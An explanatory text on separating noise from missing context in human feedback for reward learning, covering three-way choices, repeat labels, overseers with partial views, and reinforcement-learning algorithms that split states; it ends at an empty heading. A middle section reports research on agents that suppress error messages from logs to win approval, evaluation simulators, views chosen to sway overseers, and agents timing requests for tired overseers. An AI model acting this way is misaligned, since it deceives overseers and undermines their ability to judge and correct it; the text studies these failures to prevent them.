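Under an assumed form of noise, choices among three responses show how preferences vary across a population, even without a second answer from the same person. The proof of Chidambaram and colleagues' result on weighted features, discussed in the previous section, requires that the features vary enough, that users' weights are independent of the responses they see, and that the distribution of weights does not have extremely heavy tails.

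They also prove that comparisons of two responses are enough if each user makes many varied ones. The number per user has to grow with the number of parameters in the reward model, so this is impractical for large models.

Their experiment used three artificial personality types. Two were exact opposites, each with 30% of the users, and the third had the other 40%. Each simulated user made one choice between phrases describing a personality. The method alternated between estimating each user's type and training a separate language model for each type. For the two opposite types, the best of the resulting models predicted preferences with 58% accuracy after training on three-way choices, against 52% and 55% after training on pairs. For the third type, pairs did slightly better, at 65% against 63%. Models trained on plentiful data labeled with the true types reached 71% to 77%. Identifiability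 concerns what can be learned from unlimited data, and in this test a good part of the gap to the models trained with true types remained.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different noise model. It treats the values a person places on all the options as one draw from a multivariate normal distribution, whose covariances capture patterns such as people who like one film tending to like its sequel. If every option has the same average value, people split evenly on every pair whatever the covariances are, so pairwise comparisons carry no information about them. The paper proves that pairwise comparisons are insufficient whatever the averages are, and that choices of the best of three options identify both the averages and the covariances, up to a shift and a rescaling that never affect choices.

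Three-way choices work because they help to reveal complete rankings. Option *j* beats *k* either when *j* is the best of the three or when the order is *i*, *j*, *k*. The probability of that order is therefore

$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = P(j \succ k) - P(j \text{ is best of } i, j, k).$$

With three options there are six such orders, and their probabilities determine how the values move together.

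In simulations, each model received a user's ranking of four options and had to predict the user's choice between two others. When the options' true values had equal averages and strong correlations, a model trained on pairwise choices was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, while one trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time. When the true values were uncorrelated, the model trained on pairwise choices found correlations that didn't exist. A more flexible reward model may therefore not discover missing context by itself, and can infer false context instead.

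The gains on real ratings were smaller. On sushi rankings where every person had ranked every item, accuracy was 68% with three-way choices, 65% with pairs, and 66% for a simple model that ignores correlations. For Netflix films with at least 150,000 ratings, accuracy was 61%, 56% and 61%, respectively. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the modest improvement over the simple model to strong average preferences in these datasets.

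The number of three-way answers their method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and they prove that no method can do much better. But their guarantee also contains a factor of γ⁻²⁴, where γ is a lower limit on the probability of every order of three options. Since there are six orders, γ is at most 1/6, and the factor is at least about 5 × 10¹⁸. The guarantee therefore shows how the number of answers needed grows, but it is no use for deciding how many to collect.

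Three-way choices also don't show whether a correlation lasts, because a passing mood that raises the value of two options together has the same effect on a single choice as a permanent taste for both. Distinguishing the mood from the taste requires asking the same person again.

### A decision rule and the number of answers it needs

Saravanan and colleagues turn their quantities into a rule with three actions. The designer sets one threshold for α and another for τ, and the learner then treats each query as follows:

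- If α is above its threshold, query: ask for richer feedback or abstain.
- If α is not above its threshold but τ is, personalise.
- If neither is above its threshold, denoise by averaging the answers.

Non-binary mass takes precedence as a precaution, because neither averaging nor personalising makes sense if people have no preference. If a robot measures τ between doors instead of between people, the natural counterpart of "personalise" is to add a feature.

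Estimates near a threshold can fall on the wrong side. Let Γ be the margin, the smallest distance between any true τ or α and its threshold. For *Q* queries, the paper gives numbers of answers that are sufficient for the rule to choose the right action for all of them, with a probability of failure of at most δ:

| Type of answer | Sufficient number per query | Γ = 0.1, *Q* = 100, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---:|
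| Repeat pairs | (32/Γ²) ln(6*Q*/δ) | about 30,000 |
| Single anonymous labels | (128/Γ²) ln(6*Q*/δ) | about 120,000 |
| Labels with an abstain option | (2/Γ²) ln(6*Q*/δ) | about 1,900 |

The logarithm is ln(12,000), or 9.39, so the number of repeat pairs per query is 3,200 × 9.39, or about 30,000. The total for 100 queries is about three million. The margin affects the number per query more than the number of queries does, because doubling the margin to 0.2 cuts it to a quarter, while reducing the task to a single query only halves it.

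The paper's simulation, described in the previous section, used far less data than the bound requires. Each of its 360 queries had 512 anonymous labels, between 2 and 64 repeat pairs, and as many labels with an abstain option as repeat pairs. The margin was 0.13, for which the bound requires about 20,000 repeat pairs per query. Saravanan and colleagues report that the rule still recovered all three actions reliably when it used every type of answer. Without abstentions it missed the queries that needed richer feedback, and without repeats it confused personalising with denoising.

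The bound guarantees a correct result for every query, while the simulation measured the average share of queries with correct results. With 64 pairs, the standard error of the estimated τ is about 0.12, nearly as large as the margin. Under a normal approximation, about 15% of the queries that called for averaging would still have an estimated τ above the threshold. That error rate may be tolerable for a first screening, but not if each mistake means that a robot averages away a correct refusal.

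The bound is also loose because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which covers the worst case for any bounded data. The same normal approximation suggests that about 1,000 repeat pairs per query would be enough for a margin of 0.1 and 100 queries near the noise world, if the average approval rate were already well known. The door example needed only three repeats because it compared two extreme worlds, which is much easier than deciding whether τ is 0.1 or 0.2.

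The simplest estimate of τ is also biased when there are few single labels. It subtracts the square of the observed average, which makes it too low by (1 − μ²)/*n* on average, where *n* is the number of single labels. With the robot's 30 labels, the bias is 0.028. Saravanan and colleagues give a correction that removes it.

### What spoils a repeat

The identity requires two independent answers from an unchanged source, and memory breaks that independence. Suppose an overseer in the noise world remembers half of the earlier answers and repeats them to stay consistent. Two answers about the same door then differ only 21% of the time instead of 42%. The robot would estimate τ as 0.42 and attribute half of the variation to a missing feature, although every refusal was a mistake. Lapses of attention have the same effect if the overseer gives both answers during the same period of distraction.

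Changed opinions instead raise the noise estimate. If an overseer in the context world reconsiders and reverses the answer at one door in ten, the robot will measure a 10% contradiction rate and count it as noise, even if both answers were deliberate.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later scored 250 of the texts again. In the first round, the correlations between annotators on these texts ranged from 0.09 to 0.24. In the second, the two annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.68, which was higher than the correlation between either annotator's old and new scores. Stable opinions with the same amount of random error in both rounds would not produce this pattern. The annotators must have become more careful, changed how they understood the scale, or both, and the repeat identity doesn't account for either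 change.

Changes can also follow a pattern across items. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's function, then did it again months later. The boundaries fell in much the same places, but the labels differed. The functions came in a similar order, shifted by one step. Such a shift changes many labels at once, so treating every segment as an independent repeat would exaggerate the evidence for random error. With one reader and three texts, the study shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

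An annotator's measured consistency also depends on how broad the categories are. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), one annotator changed 54% of exact labels after three months. But among images given a visibility class in both rounds, 89% stayed in the same broad group of good or poor visibility. A learner should therefore measure consistency between repeated labels on the distinction that matters for its decision.

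Overseers may remember their first answer if a question is repeated after a short interval, and their opinions may change over a long one. Designers can try several intervals and compare how often the answers contradict each other. Fading memory and changing opinions both raise the rate of contradiction over time, so a flat rate is some evidence that neither matters much.

### Acting or asking

A robot at a door can't always wait until it has enough repeats, so it has to decide whether to act on its current estimate or ask the overseer. Suppose opening the door scores +1 if that's acceptable and −10 if it isn't, and leaving it closed scores 0. Asking subtracts 0.5 and produces an error-free answer, perhaps because the overseer stops to inspect the door, which they didn't do for the earlier quick approvals.

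Let *p* be the probability that the robot is in the context world, where 30% of the doors are pull doors. Otherwise it is in the noise world, where every door is safe to open. The probability that opening this door is unacceptable is then 0.3*p*. If the robot acts without asking, its expected value is

$$(1-0.3p)\times 1 + 0.3p\times(-10) = 1-3.3p.$$

If it asks, it opens the door after a yes and leaves it closed after a no, for an expected value of

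$$(1-0.3p)\times 1 + 0.3p\times 0 - 0.5 = 0.5-0.3p.$$

Acting is better when 1 − 3.3*p* > 0.5 − 0.3*p*, which simplifies to *p* < 1/6. At *p* = 1/6, both options are worth 0.45.

The benefit of a successful delivery cancels out, because the robot gets it at every acceptable door whether it asks or not. The choice then depends only on how the burden of asking compares with the expected harm of not asking. If the harm is 100 instead of 10, the threshold falls to one in sixty.

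If designers put the odds at ten to one in favour of noise, the probability *p* of missing context is 1/11, or about 9%. Opening the door without asking is then worth 0.70 and asking is worth 0.47, so the robot should open the door. After three confirmed refusals, *p* is about 79%. Opening the door without asking is then worth −1.6 and asking is worth 0.26, so the robot should ask.

The threshold also depends on the quality of the answer. If the overseer in the noise world is as distracted as before and wrongly refuses 30% of the time, asking is worth 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in either world. The robot should then act without asking if *p* is below about 24%.

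## When the overseer is the one who lacks context

The comparison between acting and asking was based on an overseer who inspects the door before answering. In the dark corridors example, the overseer sees only the camera image and refuses 9 of 30 requests as a precaution, although the robot's laser scanner shows that nobody is near the door. If every door is a push door, the robot represents everything that determines whether opening one is acceptable, but it still gets conflicting answers for the same action in the same situation.

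With perceptual aliasing, several real situations share one representation. Here one situation *s* gives the overseer several possible views *o*, and the approval rate is a mixture over views:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid s, a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid s)\; P(\text{yes} \mid o, a).$$

Repeat labels and crossed designs don't reveal the difference. An overseer who rejudges the recording of a dark corridor sees the same dark picture and refuses again, and equally cautious colleagues also refuse. All the variance therefore falls in the door component, as it did with pull doors, so the designers look for a feature of the situation that predicts the answers. They find that the brightness of the corridor predicts all 30.

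### The reward that partial views teach

*When Your AIs Deceive You* gives a formal model of this case. An observation function *O* maps what really happened, *s*, to what the overseer saw, *O(s)*. From an observation *o* the overseer forms a belief *B(s′ | o)*, which assigns a probability to each course of events *s′* that might lie behind it. Let *G(s)* be the return, the total reward that *s* deserves by the overseer's own values. The overseer can't judge by *G(s)*, so they judge by its expected value under their belief. A learner that assumes the overseer saw everything then learns, up to a constant,

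$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\; G(s').$$

With unlimited comparisons, training selects the policy with the highest average *G*<sub>obs</sub>, written *J*<sub>obs</sub>, instead of the highest average *G*, written *J*.

Opening a door again scores +1 if it is acceptable and −10 if it isn't. Suppose an overseer sees a dark corridor and thinks there is a 20% chance that someone is standing there. Opening the door then looks worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, so the overseer sensibly refuses. The corridor is actually empty, so the robot learns a value of −1.2 for an action worth +1.

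In the model, this gap of 2.2 is an underestimation error. But if someone is crouching just outside a well-lit picture, the overseer approves an action worth −10 as if it were worth +1, an overestimation error of 11.

### Looking good at the expense of doing well

The paper derives two failures by comparing the policy that training selects with the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the selected policy has a higher *J*<sub>obs</sub> and a higher average overestimation error, so it looks better than it is. In overjustification, it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower *J*, so it sacrifices too much *J* to make a good impression. The paper compares overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

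If the course of events fully determines what the overseer sees, and training selects a worse policy over the best one, at least one of the two failures must occur. The reason is an identity that holds for every policy:

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \text{average overestimation} - \text{average underestimation}.$$

The selected policy has a higher *J*<sub>obs</sub> and a lower *J* than the best policy, so its difference *J*<sub>obs</sub> − *J* is larger. Either its overestimation error is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error is lower, which is overjustification.

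In the paper's numerical example, an agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and may then try to install a second package. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The overseer sees only a log, and the agent can suppress error messages. Hiding a failure subtracts one more point, because the overseer wants to know about failures. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried the second package and hidden a failure.

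| Policy | True value, trusting overseer | Apparent value, trusting overseer | True value, suspicious overseer | Apparent value, suspicious overseer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The trusting overseer puts the chance of a hidden failure behind the short log at 50%, and the second installation succeeds half the time. To this overseer, the short log looks worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A visible success is worth 11, so hiding errors looks worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Training therefore selects hiding errors over open logging, although hiding errors is actually worth only 3. If the overseer put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six, open logging would look best.

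Making the overseer more suspicious doesn't always help. In the columns for the suspicious overseer, the second installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver. But stopping leaves a short log, and the overseer is 90% sure that it hides a failure. Training therefore selects an installation attempt that will probably fail, because the overseer can see from the open log that the agent hid nothing. No level of suspicion would make stopping look best here, because hiding errors sometimes produces a visible success and otherwise leaves the same log as stopping.

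An overseer who reasoned ideally and knew the agent's exact policy would not be fooled. If the agent always tries and hides its errors, the short log always means failure, and this overseer would give the policy its true value of 3. In practice, training keeps changing the policy, so beliefs based on the agent's earlier behaviour go out of date.

### Interpreting feedback through the overseer's beliefs

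Designers who know what the overseer believed can treat each verdict as a judgment of that believed situation instead of the real one. Suppose the robot receives scores of +1 for opening a door onto a lit, empty corridor and −1.2 for a dark one, and its designers know that the overseer believed there was a 20% chance of a person in the dark corridor. If *h* is the harm from a person being there, then 1 − 0.2*h* = −1.2, so *h* = 11. The robot can conclude that opening a door onto a person is worth −10, and that opening one onto a dark corridor that its scanner shows to be empty is worth +1. If the designers wrongly assume a belief of 40%, they get *h* = 5.5 and the robot underestimates the harm by half. They could learn only that the expected value is negative from a single refusal, so the method needs graded scores or the frequencies of many choices.

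*When Your AIs Deceive You* tested this correction on four small simulated cases, and the correction led to the best policy in three. In the trusting-overseer case above, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the overseer's choices determine only an average of the rewards for succeeding with and without suppression. A reward function that strongly favours suppressing errors can match every choice the overseer makes, even when the designers know the overseer's beliefs exactly.

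People rarely hold a probability for every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features. Each option has true feature strengths λ<sub>*i*</sub> and believed strengths ε<sub>*i*</sub>, and the overseer attaches a value *R<sub>i</sub>* to each feature. The true return and the feedback are then

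$$G = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i, \qquad G_{\text{feedback}} = \sum_i \varepsilon_i R_i.$$

In one of their examples, a reviewer rates blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. If the reviewer notices no vulnerabilities in any block, the feedback contains no information about how good or bad they are, so even a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits the feedback perfectly. Adding a block in which the reviewer spots a vulnerability removes the ambiguity.

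Suppose valid code is worth 2 and a vulnerability is worth −6. The reviewer scores two blocks of valid code, each with a vulnerability. They spot the first vulnerability and give that block −4, but miss the second and give that block +2. A learner that detects both vulnerabilities gets conflicting scores for blocks with the same features, and averaging them gives −1. With information about which vulnerability the reviewer missed, it can calculate that a vulnerability is worth −6 and correctly score both blocks at −4.

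Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the true return if every option's true feature strengths are a weighted combination of the strengths the overseer believed they saw. The overseer can therefore misjudge many cases, but has to notice each kind of problem at least sometimes.

The designers still need to find out what the overseer believed. Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model's internal representations as the features, and a second version of the model to stand in for the overseer. Designers could show the second version only what the overseer saw, prompt it to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version from the same training run. Lang and Forré call simulating the overseer's beliefs the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments.

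Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that beliefs specified by hand don't carry over to open-ended tasks. They train a monitor that reads the agent's full record and reports deception. A separate verifier checks each report, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms it. In tests on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, their method beat the strongest alternatives by 26% at reducing deception in a role-playing task, and by up to 39.8% in completing tasks without deception. But the penalty corrects only overestimation. A robot that avoids dark corridors deceives nobody, so the monitor has nothing to report and the robot still doesn't deliver parcels there.

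### Predicting approval and deserving approval

A model of what the overseer will approve can give the same answers as a model of what deserves approval in every lit corridor, yet differ from it in every dark one. Adding brightness to the robot's reward makes the reward better at predicting what the overseer will approve but worse at identifying what deserves approval.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove related results for AI systems that answer questions about things their evaluators can't observe. They use the term "evaluation simulator" for a system that gives the answers its evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every system that maximises the training reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. Even if feedback during training is perfect, but the evaluator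 would err in some situation outside the training data, a training method that selects only for capability may still produce a simulator, because simulators and honest systems behave identically until that situation arises.

Camera angle, fatigue and order of presentation can all predict approval without affecting whether it is deserved. Camera angle is especially risky if the robot controls it, because a reward that includes the angle gives the robot an incentive to choose views that win approval, regardless of what is outside the frame. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines an interfering action as one that gives the human a less informative observation than another available action would.

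Fatigue can raise approval rates instead of lowering them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a tired overseer may quickly approve a plan that an alert one would question, and that an agent able to predict this could time its requests for when the overseer is tired. If the robot's reward treats "late in the shift" as a favourable feature, the robot learns to delay its requests about doubtful doors until the evening.

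If raters comparing two chatbot answers tend to pick the first, developers can randomise the order, which turns the bias into noise that averages out. They can also record the order and estimate its effect. The same approach works for the other variables. Designers include the variable when they fit a model of the overseer's answers, then hold it at a fixed value, such as a lit corridor, when they compute the reward. The model still predicts the overseer's answers accurately, and the policy earns no extra reward from darkness or fatigue.

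Holding brightness fixed would be a mistake if opening doors were more dangerous in the dark, for instance because people in the corridor couldn't see the robot coming. The approvals can't show whether it is more dangerous, because both explanations predict refusals in the dark.

### Would an informed, rested overseer still respond?

The designers can find out by changing what the overseer knows while leaving the situation alone. Once the overseer is rested, they return to the dark corridors and supply the missing information, for example by sending the overseer to the door. They do the same at some lit corridors for comparison. If the informed overseer approves equally often in both, darkness affected only the overseer's knowledge and should stay out of the reward. If the informed overseer still refuses in the dark, darkness belongs in the reward. If the gap in approval shrinks but doesn't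 close, both explanations are partly right, and the informed answers show how much weight darkness should get. Small samples leave room for doubt, since even an overseer who approves all 9 dark corridors on inspection might object to as many as 28% of such corridors, at 95% confidence.

An AI judge can score the same action very differently when it has more information. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a judge model scored each step of an agent's work, first from the record up to that point and then from the complete record. The steps moved an average of 3.3 places in its ranking. In one household task, the score for opening a microwave rose from 0.20 to 0.66 once the record included the agent later heating a mug in it, and to 0.76 with the complete record.

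Giving the overseer the missing information may not be enough. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct customer-service records, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Many of the faults left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge model that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct records just as often, so it could not tell them apart. When the same model saw all the steps and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct records. When it saw all the steps but had to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and correct records fell from 100 percentage points to 69. An overseer at the dark door also needs both the scanner reading and a reason to consult it.

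The original overseer is often the best person to answer, because a colleague's different verdict could reflect different values instead of better information. When inspecting every door is impractical, designers can send the overseer to a random sample and use the results to correct the remote answers. When an action's effects come later, the missing information may be the outcome. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators saw simulated consequences before they rated an AI adviser. Training on their ratings served users better than training on immediate reactions, both in simulations and in experiments with people. This helps only as far as the simulated consequences are realistic.

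The robot could also tell the overseer that the corridor is empty. This is easy, but the overseer then relies on the system being evaluated, and a robot that has become an evaluation simulator would report whatever the overseer was inclined to believe. A raw scanner image, or a second sensor outside the robot's control, is safer evidence.

The designers should record what each person who answers could see. Otherwise, an informed approval and an uninformed refusal of the same door look like inconsistent answers. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) classifies evaluators by the information they can access, separately from what they measure, and does not rank evaluators with different access against each other.

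### Wishes that look like distortions

A variable with no bearing on safety or success can still reflect what people want, so designers who delete every such variable without running the test would discard real wishes. A passenger may take over because cars are queuing behind, even though they know waiting is safe. Someone working late may not want a robot to come in unannounced from a dark corridor, even if they are certain it is harmless. These people would give the same answer when fully informed, so the variable belongs in the reward as a matter of courtesy or comfort.

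Presentation can matter in the same way. In a second installation example in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, the overseer dislikes long logs, and the true reward includes a penalty for them. The penalty for hidden errors in the first example also reflects a wish to know about failures. A designer who treated everything about the log as only appearance would remove both penalties.

Fatigue is harder to classify, because it can affect what a person needs as well as how well they judge. A tired rater who picks the shorter of two answers on behalf of other users is probably saving effort, and a rested rater's choice is better evidence of what those users want. But a tired user who asks a chatbot for a short answer has a good reason to want one. The designers should ask rested users how the chatbot should respond to them when they are tired, rather than what they would prefer when rested. Even when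 rested, some people will answer differently from one day to the next, so the test will have no single result for them.

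## Simulated agents that split states when rewards conflict

The choice between averaging conflicting feedback and adding a feature first came up in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Rewards conflict when the same action earns high and low rewards in situations that look the same to the agent. In the 1990s, researchers built agents that begin with few distinctions and split a state when the evidence justifies it.

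The proof that anonymous labels can't separate noise from context still applies to these agents, but they have more information than the labels alone. Each reward comes with a record of what the sensors showed at the time and what the agent saw and did beforehand. A split test can check whether rewards vary with any item in that record. If pull doors turn up at random and nothing in the robot's record correlates with the handle, the test will treat the conflict as noise.

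Most of the tests compare returns instead of single rewards. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every further step into the future. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the average return from an action in a given state.

### The G algorithm

*Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning* (Chapman and Kaelbling, 1991) presented the G algorithm, which suits agents with many yes-or-no sensors, most of them irrelevant to the task. The algorithm starts by treating the whole world as one state. For each sensor bit, it keeps separate statistics on the rewards and returns that follow when the bit is on and when it is off. If a Student's t-test finds that the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, the algorithm splits the state on that bit and repeats the process within each half.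 The result is a decision tree that includes only the bits that passed the test, and its leaves are the agent's states.

In one simulated domain, the G algorithm reliably found the best policy, while a neural network trained by backpropagation failed to find it in every run, under many parameter settings. Chapman and Kaelbling also valued the algorithm's statistical basis because it makes success and failure easy to predict. The algorithm predictably fails when bits matter only in combination. It also considers only current sensor readings, so it can't use something the agent saw a moment ago and no longer sees.

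### Utile Distinction Memory

McCallum (1993), in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, extended splitting to memory. The word "utile" refers to the rule that the agent splits a state only when doing so helps to predict utility, meaning the expected return. The algorithm, UDM for short, works in rounds:

1. It starts with one state for each distinct observation.
2. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps. A standard procedure called Baum-Welch then re-estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.
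3. For each state, UDM groups the returns by the state the agent came from and the action it took next.
4. It computes a confidence interval for the average return in each group. If two intervals for the same action don't overlap, UDM makes copies of the state, one for each cluster of overlapping intervals, and divides the incoming routes among them.
5. It merges copies whose intervals all overlap, provided that one copy's incoming routes are a subset of the other's.

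McCallum's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, explains why widely varying rewards alone don't justify splitting a state. Rewards can also vary because the world is random, and then no added distinction would make them predictable. UDM therefore checks whether returns differ between visits to the state that have different pasts.

One test maze is shaped like an M. A corridor of five squares runs along the top, and three dead-end legs, each two squares long, extend down from it. The goal is at the bottom of the middle leg. The agent senses only whether each of its four sides has a wall, so the upper squares of the three legs look identical. From those squares, it should go down in the middle leg and up in the other two.

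UDM began with six states, one for each pattern of walls. It first split the state for the upper squares, because returns depended on where the agent had entered from. It could then split the state for the bottom squares, but only because the state above them now had two versions. It ended with nine states for the maze's eleven squares, and kept the left and right legs merged because they call for the same actions.

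Chrisman's Perceptual Distinctions Approach (1992) splits states whenever this helps to predict observations. A delivery robot using it might have to distinguish doors by their posters to predict what its camera will show next. UDM would split states by poster only if this helped to predict return. McCallum's aim is for the difficulty of learning to depend on the task rather than on everything the agent can perceive.

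Observations can still be useful where rewards are sparse. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trained neural networks on tasks with a known hidden state. Reward alone taught the state in simple tasks, but one standard method struggled with a harder task when rewards were sparse. An extra observation channel that revealed a little of the state brought the reward to 0.90. Also training the network to predict that channel raised the reward only to 0.93, but raised it from 0.61 to 0.80 in conditions unlike those in training.

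McCallum gives a counterexample showing that an agent may need to separate situations even when they call for the same action. To illustrate with numbers, suppose a robot should open both door A and door B, and earns 10 points for opening A and 5 for opening B. It loses 2 points getting to A and 1 getting to B, so it should go to A, for a total of 8 points instead of 4. If it merges the doors because the right action is the same at both, it gives them the same value, and B looks better because the robot loses fewer points getting there. The utile distinction test therefore separates situations if either the best action or the expected return differs.

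### Utile Suffix Memory and U-Tree

UDM learned slowly, taking 1,500 and 2,500 steps on two mazes and failing to solve two others within 10,000. It also had trouble with memories longer than one step, because each split had to show a benefit by itself. An intermediate method, Nearest Sequence Memory, stored every experience and looked up the ones whose histories best matched the current history. It learned all four mazes in 74 to 395 steps. But it had no split test, so it couldn't distinguish randomness from structure and handled noise poorly.

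*Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State* (McCallum, 1995) introduced Utile Suffix Memory (USM), an algorithm that combines stored experience with a statistical test. USM saves each step as an instance containing an action, the observation and reward that followed, and a link to the previous instance. A tree sorts the instances by their recent history. The first level branches on the latest observation, the second on the action before it, the third on the observation before that, and so on. The leaves are the agent's states, and a deeper leaf represents a longer memory.

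Below its leaves, USM keeps a fringe of provisional branches that it does not yet use to choose actions. For the action that the agent currently prefers at a leaf, USM compares the returns in each fringe node with those in the leaf above. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the test finds a difference, the fringe node becomes a leaf and USM adds a new fringe beneath it. The new leaf receives the old instances that belong to it, whereas UDM must collect its split statistics again after every change.

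U-Tree extends USM by breaking each observation into separate features. A branch can use any one feature, from the present or from a given number of steps back, so the same tree handles both selective attention and memory. The fringe can be several levels deep. The rest of the procedure is the same as in USM.

*Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (McCallum, 1996) describes U-Tree's performance in a driving simulation. The agent steered through traffic on a four-lane highway, choosing where to look and when to change lanes. It lost 10 points for scraping a slower truck and 1 point while a faster truck behind it was honking, and otherwise gained 0.1. The sensors could produce over 2,500 different readings, which included the colours of trucks, though colour had no effect on the rewards. Some decisions required a memory of three steps, so an agent that remembered everything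 for three steps would need 2,500³, or about 16 billion, states. U-Tree used 143 states and outperformed a policy an expert had written by hand in two hours.

Dabney and McGovern (2010) later used the same test in *Multi-Modal Utile Distinctions* to build trees from several kinds of observation at once, and added a way to restructure the trees as learning continues.

### One split test with numbers

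Suppose the delivery robot earns points for each delivery instead of approvals. It has gone through closed doors 20 times, with returns ranging from 2 to 12 and averaging 7. Its record shows which corridor it came from and the colour of the door:

| Candidate feature | Returns | Average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| From the east corridor | 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 9 | 7.7 to 10.3 |
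| From the west corridor | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 5 | 3.7 to 6.3 |
| Red door | 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 8, 8, 9, 10, 12 | 7 | 4.9 to 9.1 |
| Green door | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 7 | 5.2 to 8.8 |

For the east corridor, the standard deviation is 1.83, so the standard error is 1.83/√10, or 0.58. With ten observations, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors, or 1.3 points, on either side of the average. The intervals for the two corridors don't overlap, so UDM's rule splits the state on where the robot came from. The intervals for the two colours overlap almost completely, so it doesn't split on colour.

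The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test leads to the same decisions. In the west corridor, 80% of returns are 6 or lower, compared with 10% in the east, a gap of 0.7. If the corridor made no difference, a gap that large would occur at most about 1% of the time. The largest gap between red and green doors is 0.1.

The two tests can also give different results. If one corridor always gave a return of 5 and the other gave 0 or 10 equally often, the averages would be equal but the distributions would differ. With enough data, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would split the state, even though the split wouldn't help an agent that maximizes only average return.

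UDM and USM also calculate returns differently. UDM adds up the rewards the agent received, because McCallum considered the Q-values of a state that might be aliased too unreliable for the test. USM adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next leaf. This is less noisy, but if the next leaf merges good and bad situations, its average value can hide the difference the test is meant to detect.

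### Noisy sensors

The main difficulty in the mazes so far was that different places looked the same. With a faulty sensor, the same place can also look different from one visit to the next. In *Resolving Perceptual Aliasing In The Presence Of Noisy Sensors* (2004), Brafman and Shani tested how well several methods handled both problems.

They used two of McCallum's mazes and gave each of the agent's four wall sensors the same chance of being right. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, hitting a wall cost 1 and every move cost 0.1. Each agent learned for 50,000 steps, and the results are average rewards per step over the last 5,000, across ten runs. Q-learning and Sarsa(λ) are standard learning methods, which here based their decisions on the last two observations. The table covers the first maze:

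| Accuracy of each sensor | All four sensors right | Q-learning | Sarsa(λ) | USM | Noisy USM |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 100% | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| 95% | 81% | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| 85% | 52% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

USM's reward fell 70% from the top row to the bottom. USM stores each experience under the exact sequence of observations, and at 85% accuracy only 27% of two-observation sequences contain no errors (0.52²). The other 73% are stored in the wrong leaves, or in leaves for sequences so rare that the agent learns little about them.

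The remedy, Noisy Utile Suffix Memory (NUSM), stores each experience under several sequences, with a weight for each. The weight for a possible true observation is the probability that the sensors would turn it into what the agent saw. With four sensors that are each 85% accurate, the observation the agent saw gets a weight of 0.85⁴, or 0.52. Each of the four observations that differ in one sensor gets 0.85³ × 0.15, or 0.09, and the others share the remainder. The agent can then use experience from a common sequence when it sees a rare, garbled one that resembles it.

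NUSM also did better than USM in the second maze at 85% accuracy, with a reward of 0.75 against 0.61. Sarsa(λ), the closest competitor in the first maze, fell to 0.29 in the second. It was also sensitive to the length of its memory, and its reward in the first maze at 85% accuracy was only 0.05 when it remembered three observations instead of two.

NUSM relies on a known error rate for the sensors. Engineers can often measure this by pointing a sensor at a known wall, which is easier than measuring how often a person errs. The weights affect only the Q-values. Brafman and Shani still chose splits by comparing identical sequences, because using the weighted ones gave slightly more reward but a much larger tree. The gain in the table therefore comes from better averaging within the same set of states rather than from finding better features.

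### Two value estimates that should agree

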